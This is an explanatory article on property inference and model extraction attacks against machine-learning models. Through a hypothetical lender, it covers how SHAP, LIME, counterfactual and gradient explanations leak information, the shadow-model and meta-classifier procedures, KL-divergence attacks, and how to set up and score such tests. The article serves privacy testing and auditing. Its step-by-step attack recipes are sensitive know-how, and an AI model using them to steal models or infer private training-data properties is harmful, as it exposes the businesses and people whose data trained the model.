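# Property inference and model extraction attacks on machine-learning models, and what explanations add to them

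## What the two attacks take and what an explanation contains

Property inference and model extraction are attacks on machine-learning models, which are programs fitted to past examples to predict new cases. In both, the attacker sends inputs to a finished model and studies its outputs, without needing to break into a system. Property inference, also called distribution inference, uses the outputs to learn a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of records that belong to people under 25. Model extraction uses them to recover the model's parameters or build a copy that behaves the same way.

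Many services now attach an explanation to each answer. *A Survey of Privacy-Preserving Model Explanations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2024) notes that Google, Microsoft and IBM have built explanation toolkits into their machine-learning products. An explanation helps a customer understand a decision, but it also gives an attacker more information than the decision alone.

### A lender with two secrets

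A hypothetical lender trains a model on the records of 10,000 past customers. Car dealers and shops pay to use the model. A dealer sends in an applicant's details, and the service returns a decision and an explanation of it.

The lender's model is the target model. Its training data are the records of past customers, including whether each one repaid. Each request from a dealer is a query. The answer contains a label (approved or refused) and sometimes a confidence score, a number for how strongly the model favors approval. The attacker has neither the model's parameters nor its training data.

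The lender has two things to hide. One is the makeup of its customer base. A rival that learns that 40 percent of the customers are under 25 can aim its own offers at that age group. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) gives other examples: the ratio of men to women in a training set, and the general mood of a company's staff, inferred from a spam filter that the company trained on internal email. The property need not be one of the model's inputs, so leaving age out of the model would not ensure that the customers' age distribution stays hidden. An auditor could also use property inference to find out whether a training set under-represents some group, as *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) points out.

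The lender's other secret is the scoring function. A competitor with a good copy avoids the cost of collecting years of repayment data, and a dealer with one can stop paying per query. A dishonest broker could try variations of an application on the copy until one passes, without the lender knowing. The US standards agency NIST (2025) adds that extraction is often a step toward further attacks, because an attacker who knows a model's parameters can mount stronger attacks than one who can only send queries.

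In model extraction, the attacker collects the target's answers and trains a surrogate model to reproduce them. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the target give the same answer. A common method of property inference uses shadow models, which the attacker trains on data with a known property. For example, the attacker might train some on data in which 20 percent of borrowers are under 25 and others on data in which 40 percent are. The attacker then learns how the two groups' answers differ and checks which group the lender's model resembles. This method requires auxiliary data, records the attacker already holds that are similar to the lender's.

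A better-known family of attacks aims at individuals. In membership inference, the attacker wants to know whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which here would reveal that the person once borrowed from the lender. In attribute inference, the attacker knows some facts about a person and uses the model to fill in a missing one, such as income. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs a record, or a typical member of some class, from what the model returns. (Usage varies, and some researchers count attribute inference as partial inversion.)

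The lender's two secrets, the share of customers under 25 and the scoring function, are of a different kind. Deleting one customer from a file of 10,000 changes the share by at most about a hundredth of a percentage point, so a guarantee that hides each person's presence can still leave the share exposed. The scoring function is not a fact about any customer, and Salem and colleagues leave model stealing out of their formal framework because it does not directly reveal anything about the training data. NIST classes model stealing as a privacy attack, but explains in a footnote that the privacy loss is a loss of confidential information about the model.

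### Four explanations of one refusal

Suppose the lender's model takes three inputs: yearly income in thousands of dollars, the percentage of income that goes to debt payments, and years in the current job. It computes

$$\text{score} = 20 + 0.8 \times \text{income} - 0.6 \times \text{debt} + 2 \times \text{years}$$

and the lender approves anyone who scores 45 or more. A real scoring model would have more inputs and would rarely be a plain sum, but this one is simple enough to check by hand. An applicant earns $45,000, spends 35 percent of it on debt and has been in the same job for two years. The score is 39, and the lender refuses the loan.

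Here is what the dealer would receive under four types of explanation.

| Explanation | Income | Debt | Years in job | Also returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | +0.8 per $1,000 | −0.6 per point | +2 per year | nothing |
| SHAP | −8 | −6 | −8 | base value: 61 |
| LIME | −10.7 | −12.8 | −13.3 | bins: income 38 to 52, debt above 33, years 2 or fewer |
| Counterfactual | 45 (no change) | 25 instead of 35 | 2 (no change) | new label: approved |

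The gradient, SHAP and LIME are feature attributions, which give each input a number for its part in the answer. A counterfactual describes a similar applicant whom the model would have approved. Language models can also return a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text they write before a final answer.

The input gradient is the simplest of the four. For each input, it gives the rate at which the score changes when that input rises slightly and the others stay fixed (the partial derivative of the score). The lender's model is a weighted sum, so its gradient is the same for every applicant and consists of the model's weights. In a curved model, the gradient varies between applicants and describes the model only near each one. Some models have no useful gradient. For example, the output of a set of decision trees changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

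SHAP answers a different question: how did this applicant come to score 39 when the average is 61? Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the method on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. The calculation begins with the base value, the score to expect for someone about whom nothing is known. It then reveals the applicant's inputs one at a time and records how much the expected score moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on which inputs came before it, so SHAP averages over every possible order:

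$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f_x(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of inputs, and $f_x(S)$ is the expected score given only the applicant's values for the inputs in $S$. To estimate it, the software needs background data, a set of reference records that is often a sample of the training data. A common shortcut is to treat the inputs as independent. The software replaces the inputs in $S$ with the applicant's values in each background record, keeps the other inputs unchanged, and averages the resulting scores. When $S$ is empty, nothing is replaced, so the result is the base value, the model's average output over the background data.

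For a plain sum, the independence assumption reduces all this to one line. Each SHAP value is the input's weight times the distance between the applicant's value and the background average. The lender's background records have an average income of 55, so income contributes 0.8 × (45 − 55) = −8. (Lundberg and Lee's formula for this case prints the model's constant term as the base value. That agrees with their own definition only if the weighted averages of the inputs sum to zero. The lender's constant is 20 and its base value is 61.)

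SHAP values and the base value always add up to the model's output: 61 − 8 − 6 − 8 = 39. So if the service returns the score and all the SHAP values, anyone can recover the base value by subtracting the SHAP values from the score, even if the service withholds it.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a complicated model by fitting a simple one around a single case. LIME generates many variations on the applicant, runs the target model on each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to variations closer to the applicant. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. One request can therefore make the service run the target model thousands of times; Ribeiro and colleagues report a running time for 5,000 samples.

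For tables of numbers, LIME adds a binning step. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the default procedure. The software first divides the range of each input into four bins that hold equal shares of the background data. To make a variation, it picks a bin at random for each input and draws a value from inside it. The small linear model receives only whether each input's value falls in the same bin as the applicant's. The output therefore refers to ranges, such as an income between 38 and 52 lowering the score by 10.7. For the lender's model and many samples, that figure is the income weight times the gap between the average income in the applicant's bin (45) and the average across the other three (58.3).

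LIME is coarser than SHAP. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, sampling noise aside, a LIME explanation depends only on which bins the applicant's inputs fall into. Applicants earning $39,000 and $51,000 would get identical LIME weights if their other inputs matched, while SHAP would give their incomes −12.8 and −3.2. LIME's numbers also need not add up to the model's output. Here, LIME's small model has an intercept of about 70 and predicts a score of about 33, compared with the full model's 39. The two methods also rank this applicant's inputs differently, with SHAP putting debt last and LIME putting income last.

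The bin edges disclose different information from the weights. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how explanations help extraction, stresses that LIME's default edges are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the background data, not properties of the target model. If the lender replaced its model but kept the same background records, the edge at $52,000 would stay where it was. That edge does reveal that half of the background customers earn less than $52,000. LIME can also use labels to choose the edges, and if those labels are the model's predictions, the edges can depend on the model.

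A counterfactual, which contains no weights, is an input similar to the applicant's that receives a different answer, ideally with as small a change as possible. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations to help people understand an automated decision, contest it or obtain a different one in future. The refused applicant learns that the lender would have said yes if their debt payments had been 25 percent, their income $52,500 or their time in the job five years. Any one of these changes would have been enough. Which is smallest depends on how the lender weighs a year of employment against a thousand dollars, and some services return several counterfactuals.

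All three alternatives score exactly 45, so each lies on the boundary between refusal and approval. Counterfactual methods tend to return points on or near that boundary, which is what someone copying the model most needs to locate. Some methods can also expose customers, because they search the training data for a similar person who got the other answer and return that real borrower's record, unchanged, as the "similar applicant".

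An attacker can obtain much of this material without an explanation. If the service returns scores, a dealer can resubmit the application with an income of $46,000, see the score rise from 39 to 39.8, and infer that the income weight is 0.8. Four ordinary queries are enough to recover the whole gradient of this model. If the service returns only "refused", the dealer has to search for the point at which the answer changes, which takes longer. An attacker with records of similar borrowers can also compute income quartiles close to the lender's and run LIME themselves. The base value is harder to reproduce, because it depends on both the model and records the attacker may never have seen.

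An attack's use of an explanation is therefore weak evidence that it needed one. The relevant measure is marginal leakage, the improvement over the same attack without the explanation. Marginal leakage can change with the acquisition path, the way the explanation reaches the attacker. Allana and colleagues reviewed studies published through December 2024 and found many extraction attacks that use explanations but no property inference attack that does. For both of the lender's secrets, the practical question is which of these numbers give an attacker something that predictions alone do not.

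## Setting up a test of what a model gives away

A lender that wants to know how much its explanations help an attacker can pay someone to attack the model. The result depends on what the tester may see and do. An attack that fails with 100 queries may succeed with 10,000, and an attack that needs scores will fail if the service returns only "approved" or "refused". The lender therefore has to set these conditions before anyone runs an attack.

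Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, reviewed attacks that use explanations ("SoK" stands for systematization of knowledge). They describe the conditions of any such attack with six items:

$$\mathcal{T} = \langle G, K_M, O, A_E, K_D, Q \rangle$$

$G$ is the attacker's goal, including the secret the attacker wants to learn. $K_M$ is what the attacker knows about the model, such as its type. $O$ is the prediction the service returns, such as a label or a score. $A_E$ is how the attacker gets an explanation. $K_D$ is the attacker's auxiliary data and other background knowledge. $Q$ is the query budget and whether the attacker can choose later queries after seeing earlier answers.

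The review by Oksuz and colleagues covers 25 studies found through August 2, 2026. Thirteen are on model extraction, nine on membership inference and four on model inversion or attribute inference, with one study counted twice. None is on property inference, partly because they included only those other families of attack. But Nguyen and colleagues searched for "property inference" by name, in work up to March 2024, and their classification of attacks on explanations has no such category. The lender can borrow a test of whether its scoring function can be extracted from this literature, but to test whether the model reveals the age mix of its customers, it has to start from attacks on predictions and add the explanations itself.

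### Why "black-box" is too vague

Researchers usually call an attack black-box if the attacker cannot see the model's parameters, and white-box if they can. The term "black-box" covers very different services. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (Suri and Evans, 2021) uses it for a service that returns only a label. In the black-box attacks of Magara and colleagues, the service also returns a probability for every class, and the attacker knows which type of model to copy. Oksuz and colleagues cite a study by Smitha Milli and colleagues in which the service hides its parameters but returns exact input gradients.

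Suppose the lender runs a black-box service that keeps its weights secret but returns a score and an input gradient. For the applicant refused earlier, one request returns a score of 39 and a gradient of 0.8, −0.6 and 2. An attacker who knows that the model is a weighted sum now has all three weights. Subtracting their contributions from 39 leaves the constant, 20. A label-only service is also black-box, but it would have returned only the word "refused" for the same request.

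A test specification should state separately what the attacker knows and what the service returns. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) list five levels of prediction output: the top label, the top label with its score, the scores of the top few classes, all the scores, and the logits (the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities). The precision of the output also matters, because their attack for recovering the weights of a small neural network assumes 64-bit logits, so rounding could affect it.

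The attacker's auxiliary data needs the same care. Magara and colleagues split each dataset into 75 percent for training the target, 15 percent for measuring fidelity and 10 percent for the attacker. The attacker's records then come from the same source as the target's, an advantage that a rival with quite different customers would not have. In property inference, a careless split can also make an attack look better than it is. If models trained on data with 20 percent young borrowers had 5,000 records and those trained on data with 40 percent had 10,000, an attack might detect the size of the dataset instead of the age mix. Suri and Evans used equal sizes, random sampling and no overlap between the attacker's records and the target's. They reproduced the published accuracy of earlier attacks under the original experimental designs, but accuracy fell significantly under their own.

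### Five ways to obtain an explanation

Oksuz and colleagues identify five acquisition paths. For the lender, they could look like this.

| Path | Example |
|---|---|
| Target-released | A dealer submits an application, and the service returns SHAP values with the decision. |
| Attacker-derived | The service returns only scores. The dealer runs LIME on those, or builds a surrogate and explains that. |
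| Secondary disclosure | Refused applicants post their explanation letters online, or a thief copies a dealer's files. |
| Privileged access | A contractor who is debugging the model can see which past customers' records most influenced a decision. |
| Released global artifact | The lender publishes a small decision tree that approximates its whole model. |

The target-released path is a standard product feature. *Invoke the endpoint*, a page in Amazon's AWS cloud documentation, describes an option to return predictions and SHAP values in one response. If the lender switched off such an option, dealers could still derive explanations from the scores, and anyone who had saved the published tree would still have it. Limiting queries would do little to stop someone who had stolen letters.

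Oksuz and colleagues also recommend naming the caller, the data subject and the adversary. If a rival buys stolen letters, the caller is the dealer, the data subject is the applicant and the adversary is the rival. The rival cannot choose which applicants the letters describe, so a test in which the attacker invents every applicant would not represent this case.

### Marginal leakage as a formula

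With the conditions settled, the tester runs the attack with the explanation and again without it. Oksuz and colleagues write the difference as

$$\Delta_{\text{XAI}} = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q)$$

$\Delta_{\text{XAI}}$ is the marginal leakage, where XAI stands for explainable AI. $M$ is a measure of success, with higher values being better, and $A$ is the attacker. The vertical bar means "given", $o$ is the prediction output, $e$ is the explanation, $K$ is the attacker's auxiliary knowledge and $Q$ is the query budget. If $M$ measures an error, the sign flips.

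The marginal leakage can depend on the query budget. Suppose the attacker knows that the lender's model is a weighted sum and receives scores. Let $M$ be 1 if the attacker recovers the scoring formula and 0 otherwise. With one query, the attacker succeeds with the gradient and fails without it, so the marginal leakage is 1. With four queries, the scores alone are enough, as in the earlier example, so the marginal leakage is 0.

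Holding $A$ fixed is difficult. An attack designed around counterfactuals may do badly without them only because it has no other way to look for the decision boundary. A competent attacker would find the boundary by taking an approved and a refused applicant and repeatedly testing the midpoint between them. The tester should therefore also run the strongest available attack that uses only predictions. Many published comparisons change the query strategy or the surrogate's design along with the explanation, so they do not isolate the explanation's effect.

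### Measures of success

Fidelity depends on the inputs chosen for the comparison. Jagielski and colleagues estimated how closely a copy of an image classifier could match the original if the attacker had the same training data but different random settings. They put agreement at about 93 percent on ordinary test images and about 60 percent on random inputs. Uneven classes can also make a copy seem closer to the original than it is. If the lender refuses 80 percent of applicants, a copy that refuses everyone has 80 percent fidelity. Reporting fidelity separately for applicants near the cutoff helps, because a copy is most likely to differ from the original there.

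Task accuracy is the share of cases in which the surrogate correctly predicts the real outcome, here whether a borrower repays. Suppose the lender's model wrongly refuses many reliable people who have just changed jobs. A surrogate with high fidelity repeats that mistake, and correcting it would raise the surrogate's accuracy but lower its fidelity. A rival lender would want accuracy, but a broker trying to predict which applications the lender will approve would want fidelity.

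Functional equivalence means that the surrogate and the target agree on every possible input. Their parameters can differ, because doubling the lender's weights, constant and cutoff would leave every decision unchanged. Perfect agreement on a sample does not prove equivalence. Jagielski and colleagues show that checking whether two neural networks are equivalent is NP-hard even when both sets of weights are known, so no known method is fast in all cases.

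Explanations often reduce the number of queries an attack needs without raising its final fidelity. Oksuz and colleagues recommend plotting fidelity against the number of queries, and comparing how many queries the attack needs to reach a fixed level with and without explanations. If both versions reach 95 percent after 1,000 queries, but the one with explanations passes 90 percent after 20 queries and the other after 300, comparing only their final fidelity would miss the difference.

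Suri and Evans define a game for property inference. A trainer randomly picks one of two versions of the data, for example one where 20 percent of borrowers are under 25 and one where 40 percent are, then draws a training set from it and trains a model. The attacker examines the model and guesses which version the trainer picked. Distinguishing accuracy is the probability of a correct guess, so random guessing would score 50 percent.

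The two shares need to appear next to the result, because 20 and 40 percent are easier to tell apart than 38 and 40. Suri and Evans try to put such results on one scale by converting accuracy into a number of leaked records. For shares $\alpha_0 < \alpha_1$ and distinguishing accuracy $\omega$,

$$n_{\text{leaked}} = \frac{\log\bigl(4\omega(1-\omega)\bigr)}{\log \max\left(\dfrac{\alpha_0}{\alpha_1},\ \dfrac{1-\alpha_1}{1-\alpha_0}\right)}$$

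At 90 percent accuracy, this gives 3.6 records for distinguishing 20 percent from 40 percent, and 31 for distinguishing 38 percent from 40 percent. They describe the figure as the number of records an attacker would have to draw from the training distribution to do equally well. However, the formula comes from an upper limit on accuracy, so it gives only a loose minimum. An attacker who actually drew records would need a little over 30 in the first case and about 3,900 in the second.

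Their version for attacks that estimate the share directly does not have this problem. It divides $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ by the mean squared error. If the true share is 40 percent and the typical error is 5 percentage points, the result is 0.24 / 0.0025 = 96, meaning the attack's estimate is as good as one from 96 randomly drawn records.

### What counts as one query

LIME and Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, both run the model thousands of times for one request. The default is 5,000 runs for LIME, according to its documentation, and 2,048 plus two per input for Kernel SHAP, according to the SHAP documentation. Kernel SHAP repeats these runs for each reference record. According to AWS's *Synthetic dataset*, its service runs the model 2,088 times to explain a record with 20 inputs using one reference record. By the same formula, 100 reference records would take 208,800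 runs.

Magara and colleagues count a prediction and its explanation together as one query. That is reasonable for measuring how many requests an attacker must send to a service that returns explanations, but misleading when the attacker has to generate the explanations. With 1,000 requests, an attacker could collect 1,000 LIME explanations from a service that returns them. An attacker who had to run LIME against the service would need 5,000 requests to produce one explanation at LIME's default setting. That attacker would, however, see all 5,000 predictions, which a service that runs LIME internally does not reveal, and could train a surrogate on them.

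Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of external requests, the size and precision of each response, the number of alternatives in it and, where possible, the number of internal model runs. A service that returns five counterfactuals per request discloses more than a service that returns one, even if both receive the same number of requests.

### Specifications for the lender's two secrets

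The extraction test can run on the deployed model alone, but the property test needs more models because the deployed one has only one true age mix and would give only one right or wrong guess. The tester has to train stand-in models on data with each share of young borrowers; Suri and Evans trained 1,000 for each version of the data. If the lender draws its SHAP background data from its training records, each stand-in's background data has to come from its own training records too. Otherwise, the test could miss a leak through the base value.

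The table below draws on a reporting list by Oksuz and colleagues. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Share of customers under 25 | Scoring function |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's output | A guess: 20 or 40 percent | A surrogate that approves or refuses applicants |
| Caller and adversary | A rival posing as a dealer | A dealer who wants to stop paying per query |
| Data subjects | Invented applicants | Real applicants and variations on them |
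| Knowledge of the model | Inputs, model type and size of training set | Inputs and their ranges |
| Prediction output | Label, and score to one decimal place | Label only |
| Explanation | SHAP values to one decimal place | One counterfactual per refusal |
| Acquisition path | Target-released | Target-released |
| Auxiliary data | 50,000 borrower records with ages, none from the lender | 1,000 old applications without repayment outcomes |
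| Query budget | 500 requests, all chosen in advance | 1,000 requests, chosen one at a time |
| Models to attack | 1,000 stand-ins per share, each trained on 5,000 of the lender's records | The deployed model |
| Comparison | Same attack without SHAP values; best attack on predictions alone | Same attack without counterfactuals; best attack on labels alone |
| Measure | Distinguishing accuracy, then a repeat with 30 and 40 percent | Fidelity after 10, 100 and 1,000 requests, for all held-out applicants and for those near the cutoff |
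| Cost to record | Requests and internal model runs | Requests and internal model runs |

To test another acquisition path, the tester changes that row and keeps the budget the same. For example, if the lender stopped returning SHAP values, the rival would have to compute them from scores. With three inputs and one reference record, each explanation would take up to eight requests, so 500 requests would produce at least 62 explanations instead of 500. Those explanations would use the rival's reference record, so they would not contain the lender's base value.

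## Inferring a property of the training data from a trained model

A scoring model fitted to mostly young borrowers will differ slightly from one fitted to mostly older borrowers, even if both use the same inputs and training method. Property inference detects that difference, usually using shadow models.

### The shadow-model procedure

Suppose a rival believes that either 30 or 50 percent of the lender's customers are under 25. The rival holds 50,000 borrower records with ages and repayment outcomes. The standard attack has five steps.

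1. Choose the candidate values, here 30 and 50 percent.
2. Train the shadow models. The rival draws 5,000 of its records so that 30 percent belong to people under 25, and trains a scoring model on them. It repeats this with fresh draws until it has, say, 50 models, and then trains another 50 with a share of 50 percent.
3. Turn each shadow model into a list of numbers. If the rival can see the target's parameters, the list can be the model's weights. If it can only send queries, it gives every model the same 500 invented applicants and records the 500 scores.
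4. Train a classifier to predict from a list whether the share was 30 or 50 percent. Researchers call this a meta-classifier, because its inputs describe other models.
5. Make the same kind of list from the lender's model and give it to the meta-classifier.

For a model as simple as the lender's, one weight might be enough to infer the share. Suppose the weight on years in the job averages 2.0 in the 30 percent shadow models and 1.6 in the 50 percent ones, and rarely differs from its group's average by more than 0.1. The lender's weight is 2, so the rival would conclude that the share is 30 percent.

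The rival can estimate the meta-classifier's accuracy by keeping some shadow models out of step 4 and counting how many of them it labels correctly. But those models are also trained on the rival's own records, so the estimate could be too high if the lender's customers differ in other ways.

### Attacks on the parameters

Ateniese, Felici and colleagues introduced this procedure in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (2013). They assumed full access to the target model's parameters, which a buyer might get by taking apart a software product.

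Ateniese and colleagues first attacked a speech recognizer, trying to infer whether it had been trained only on speakers of Indian English. Accent was neither an input nor an output of the recognizer. For each phoneme (a basic unit of sound), the recognizer stores averages and variances of acoustic measurements, and the meta-classifier took each phoneme's values as one list. It labeled 922 of 1,016 lists correctly, and 306 of 314 when the attack used only the five phonemes that differed most between accents. These counts are for single phonemes, so they do not measure how often the attack would be right about a whole recognizer.

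The second target was a classifier that separated web traffic from DNS traffic (the lookups that turn site names into addresses). Ateniese and colleagues trained 70 such classifiers, half on web traffic that all went to Google's search engine and half on web traffic that excluded it. The meta-classifier classified 96 percent of the lists correctly. However, the targets were support vector machines, whose parameters include some of the training records, and each list was one of those records. The attack may therefore have succeeded partly by recognizing Google traffic in the records. Ateniese and colleagues also say that their training sets were strongly biased and that a company would be unlikely to sell classifiers trained that way.

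Neural networks pose a further problem because the same model can have its weights in many different orders. A network consists of layers of units called neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on the result. Suppose the lender used a network in which one neuron responds to heavy debt and another in the same layer to a short time in the job. Swapping the two, along with their connections, changes the order of the weights but not the network's decisions. A layer of 32 neurons has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders, so a meta-classifier that reads the weights as one long list may treat two identical models as completely different.

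*Property Inference Attacks on Fully Connected Neural Networks using Permutation Invariant Representations* (Ganju, Wang and colleagues, 2018) solved this with a meta-classifier that is unaffected by the order of the neurons. It applies the same learned function to each neuron's weights and adds up the results for the layer, which gives the same sum in any order. The sums for all the layers together describe the network. Ganju's master's thesis, *Inferring properties of neural networks with intelligent designs* (2018), compared this approach with sorting the neurons and with treating the network as a graph, and found it the most effective.

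In one case study, Ganju and colleagues attacked a model that detects Bitcoin mining from a computer's performance counters. They inferred whether its training logs came from machines patched against Meltdown and Spectre, two processor vulnerabilities. An intruder could use that information to choose a method of attack.

Their best-known result was on US census data, where they reported 97 percent accuracy at telling models trained on 38 percent women from models trained on 65 percent. Suri and Evans got the same result with the original design, but only 62 percent with the stricter design described earlier, which also kept the balance of labels equal. Under the stricter design, accuracy was still 99.9 percent for a more extreme comparison, between training data with no white people and data that was 87 percent white.

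### Attacks that need only queries

The lender's dealers can see the model's answers but not its parameters. The simplest attack for them, which Suri and Evans call the Loss Test, needs no shadow models. The rival assembles two sets of past loans with known outcomes, one with 30 percent young borrowers and one with 50 percent, and checks which set the lender's model predicts more accurately. The test relies on a model being most accurate on data like its training data.

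That idea fails when one group is harder to predict. Suppose the models had these accuracies:

| Share under 25 in training data | On young borrowers | On older borrowers | On the 30 percent test set | On the 50 percent test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 70% | 85% | 80.5% | 77.5% |
| 50 percent | 74% | 84% | 81.0% | 79.0% |

Both models do better on the 30 percent test set, so the Loss Test would give "30 percent" for both. The Threshold Test, also by Suri and Evans, corrects for this with shadow models. The rival finds the test set on which the two groups of shadow models differ most, here the 50 percent set, and sets a cutoff between their scores at about 78 percent. If the lender's model scores above the cutoff, the rival infers a share of 50 percent.

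Accuracy compresses all the answers into one number and discards much of what the service returned. Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, compare the predicted probabilities instead. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(N \parallel M) = \sum_{c} N(x)_c \log \frac{N(x)_c}{M(x)_c}$$

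Here $N(x)_c$ is the probability that a shadow model gives to outcome $c$ for applicant $x$, and $M(x)_c$ is the target's. Suppose the target gives an applicant an 80 percent chance of repaying. A shadow model trained on data with a 30 percent share gives 70 percent, and one trained on data with a 50 percent share gives 78 percent. Their divergences from the target are 0.028 and 0.001, so this comparison suggests a share of 50 percent. The attack averages over many applicants and repeats the comparison for pairs of shadow models, one from each group. With fifty models per group, there are 2,500 possible pairs.

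The next table shows how accurately three attacks by Suri and colleagues distinguish a 50 percent share from a 20 percent share. The last column gives the results of an attack on the parameters that uses the method of Ganju and colleagues.

| What the target predicts | Property | Threshold Test | KL attack | Attack on parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, from census data | Women | 50.0% | 89.8% | 78.6% |
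| Surgical procedure, from hospital records | Women | 50.0% | 89.3% | 50.0% |
| Smiling, from photographs | Women | 54.4% | 89.6% | 57.6% |
| Open mouth, from photographs | Wavy hair | 52.0% | 56.8% | 92.0% |
| Open mouth, from photographs | High cheekbones | 50.0% | 84.6% | 95.8% |
| Age, from X-rays of hands | Women | 90.0% | 99.9% | 99.4% |

The KL attack beats the attack on the parameters in four of the six rows, although anyone with the parameters could also run the KL attack. The meta-classifier is therefore failing to find information that is there. (Suri and colleagues' text describes the hospital data as having almost no leakage. That fits the older attacks but not the KL results in their own table.)

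Withholding the probabilities weakens the attack only a little. When the service returns just a label, Suri and colleagues treat it as a probability of 99 percent for that label. On the census data, the attack's average accuracy across a range of shares fell from 82.5 to 77.3 percent. It rose to 80.5 percent when they queried ten slightly altered versions of each input and averaged the labels, which takes ten times as many queries.

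### What 90 percent accuracy is worth

Every useful model reveals something about its training data. The lender's model exists to capture facts such as the link between time in a job and repayment, and learning those is not an attack. The guessing game of Suri and Evans separates the two kinds of fact. Its formal version starts from a public distribution $\mathcal{D}$, here borrowers in general, and two functions $\mathcal{G}_0$ and $\mathcal{G}_1$ that change its age mix to 30 and 50 percent:

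$$b \leftarrow \{0,1\}, \qquad S \sim \mathcal{G}_b(\mathcal{D}), \qquad M \leftarrow \text{train}(S), \qquad \hat{b} = \mathcal{H}(M)$$

Here $b$ is the trainer's random pick, $S$ is the training set, $M$ is the model, and $\hat{b}$ is the guess that the attack $\mathcal{H}$ produces. The attacker knows $\mathcal{D}$, $\mathcal{G}_0$ and $\mathcal{G}_1$, but general facts about borrowers do not help the attacker guess $b$, because they are the same in both versions.

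The number of leaked records comes from an upper limit on accuracy. For shares $\alpha_0 < \alpha_1$, Suri and Evans prove that someone who draws $n$ records directly from the training distribution can guess with an accuracy of at most

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\min\left\{\sqrt{1-\left(\frac{\alpha_0}{\alpha_1}\right)^{n}},\ \sqrt{1-\left(\frac{1-\alpha_1}{1-\alpha_0}\right)^{n}}\right\}$$

Setting this equal to the attack's accuracy and solving for $n$ gives their formula for $n_{\text{leaked}}$. For the lender, the two ratios are 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and 0.5/0.7 = 0.714, and the formula uses the larger one. An attack with 90 percent accuracy therefore gives

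$$n_{\text{leaked}} = \frac{\log(4 \times 0.9 \times 0.1)}{\log 0.714} = \frac{-1.022}{-0.336} \approx 3.0$$

As in the earlier examples, this is only a loose minimum. The bound allows 77 percent accuracy from a single record, but the best strategy, guessing 50 percent if the customer is under 25 and 30 percent otherwise, is right only 60 percent of the time. Reaching 90 percent accuracy takes just under 40 records. The bound is loose because the term $0.714^n$ measures the evidence from $n$ customers who are all 25 or over. A real sample contains both age groups, and their evidence partly cancels out.

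Suri and Evans conclude that, except on the X-ray data and some graph data, the best attacks they tested were less accurate than a guess based on two random records. But their formula overstates the accuracy of such a guess. It gives 89 percent for telling a dataset in which 20 percent of records have the property from one in which 50 percent do. Two records would actually give about 70 percent, and reaching 89 percent would take about 15. The attacks therefore reveal more than the comparison suggests, although 15 records is still a small sample.

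A rival with no candidate shares in mind can train shadow models at many shares and have the meta-classifier estimate the share directly. Suri and Evans did this with access to the model's parameters. The typical error was about 3 percentage points for the share of women in the X-ray data, but about 23 points for the share of women in the census data. Always guessing 50 percent would have been off by about 32 points. An estimate as rough as the census one would tell the rival little about the lender's customers.

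### Why models leak properties

Hartmann, Meynent and colleagues (2022), in *Distribution inference risks*, identify three causes of this leakage. The first is that the property changes the correct answer. Suppose that, among loan applicants with the same income, debt and time in the job, 90 percent of those under 25 repay, compared with 70 percent of the others. If 30 percent of these applicants are under 25, the overall repayment rate is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 70 = 76 percent. If half are, it is 80 percent. A well-fitted model that is not given applicants' ages will predict the overall rate in its training data, and a rival who knows the rate for each age group can use that prediction to work out the share of applicants under 25.

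If age were an input, the model could predict 90 percent for a young applicant and 70 percent for an older one, whatever the mix of ages. Hartmann and colleagues prove that the first cause disappears when the property is an input and the two versions of the data differ only in how common the property is. Leaving age out of the model can thus create a leak. Including it would not remove the other two causes, though. Sex was an input in the census experiments, and the KL attack still reached 90 percent.

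The second cause is that the model has the wrong form. Suppose an extra $1,000 of income affects repayment much more at low incomes than at high ones. The lender's model has a single income weight, so its trained value is a compromise that depends on what most customers earn. Young customers tend to earn less, so a younger customer base would produce a larger weight, even if age itself had no effect on repayment.

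Hartmann and colleagues prove the point with a smaller example, in which the true outcome is the input plus 1 but the model has no constant term. For inputs of 1, 2 and 3, the best-fitting slope is 1.43. For inputs of 2, 4 and 6, it is 1.21. Collecting more data of the same kind does not bring the slopes together. (Their derivation multiplies one term by the scaling factor where it should divide by it, but the slopes differ either way.)

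The third cause is that training data are finite. Even when a model has the right form, its estimated weights differ from the true ones by chance, and the likely size of the error depends on the data. Doubling the spread of the inputs cuts the variance of the estimated weight to a quarter. Suppose young customers have similar incomes and older customers have varied ones. A rival who knows the true income weight could then take a large error in the model's estimate as a sign of a young customer base. This signal weakens as the training set grows.

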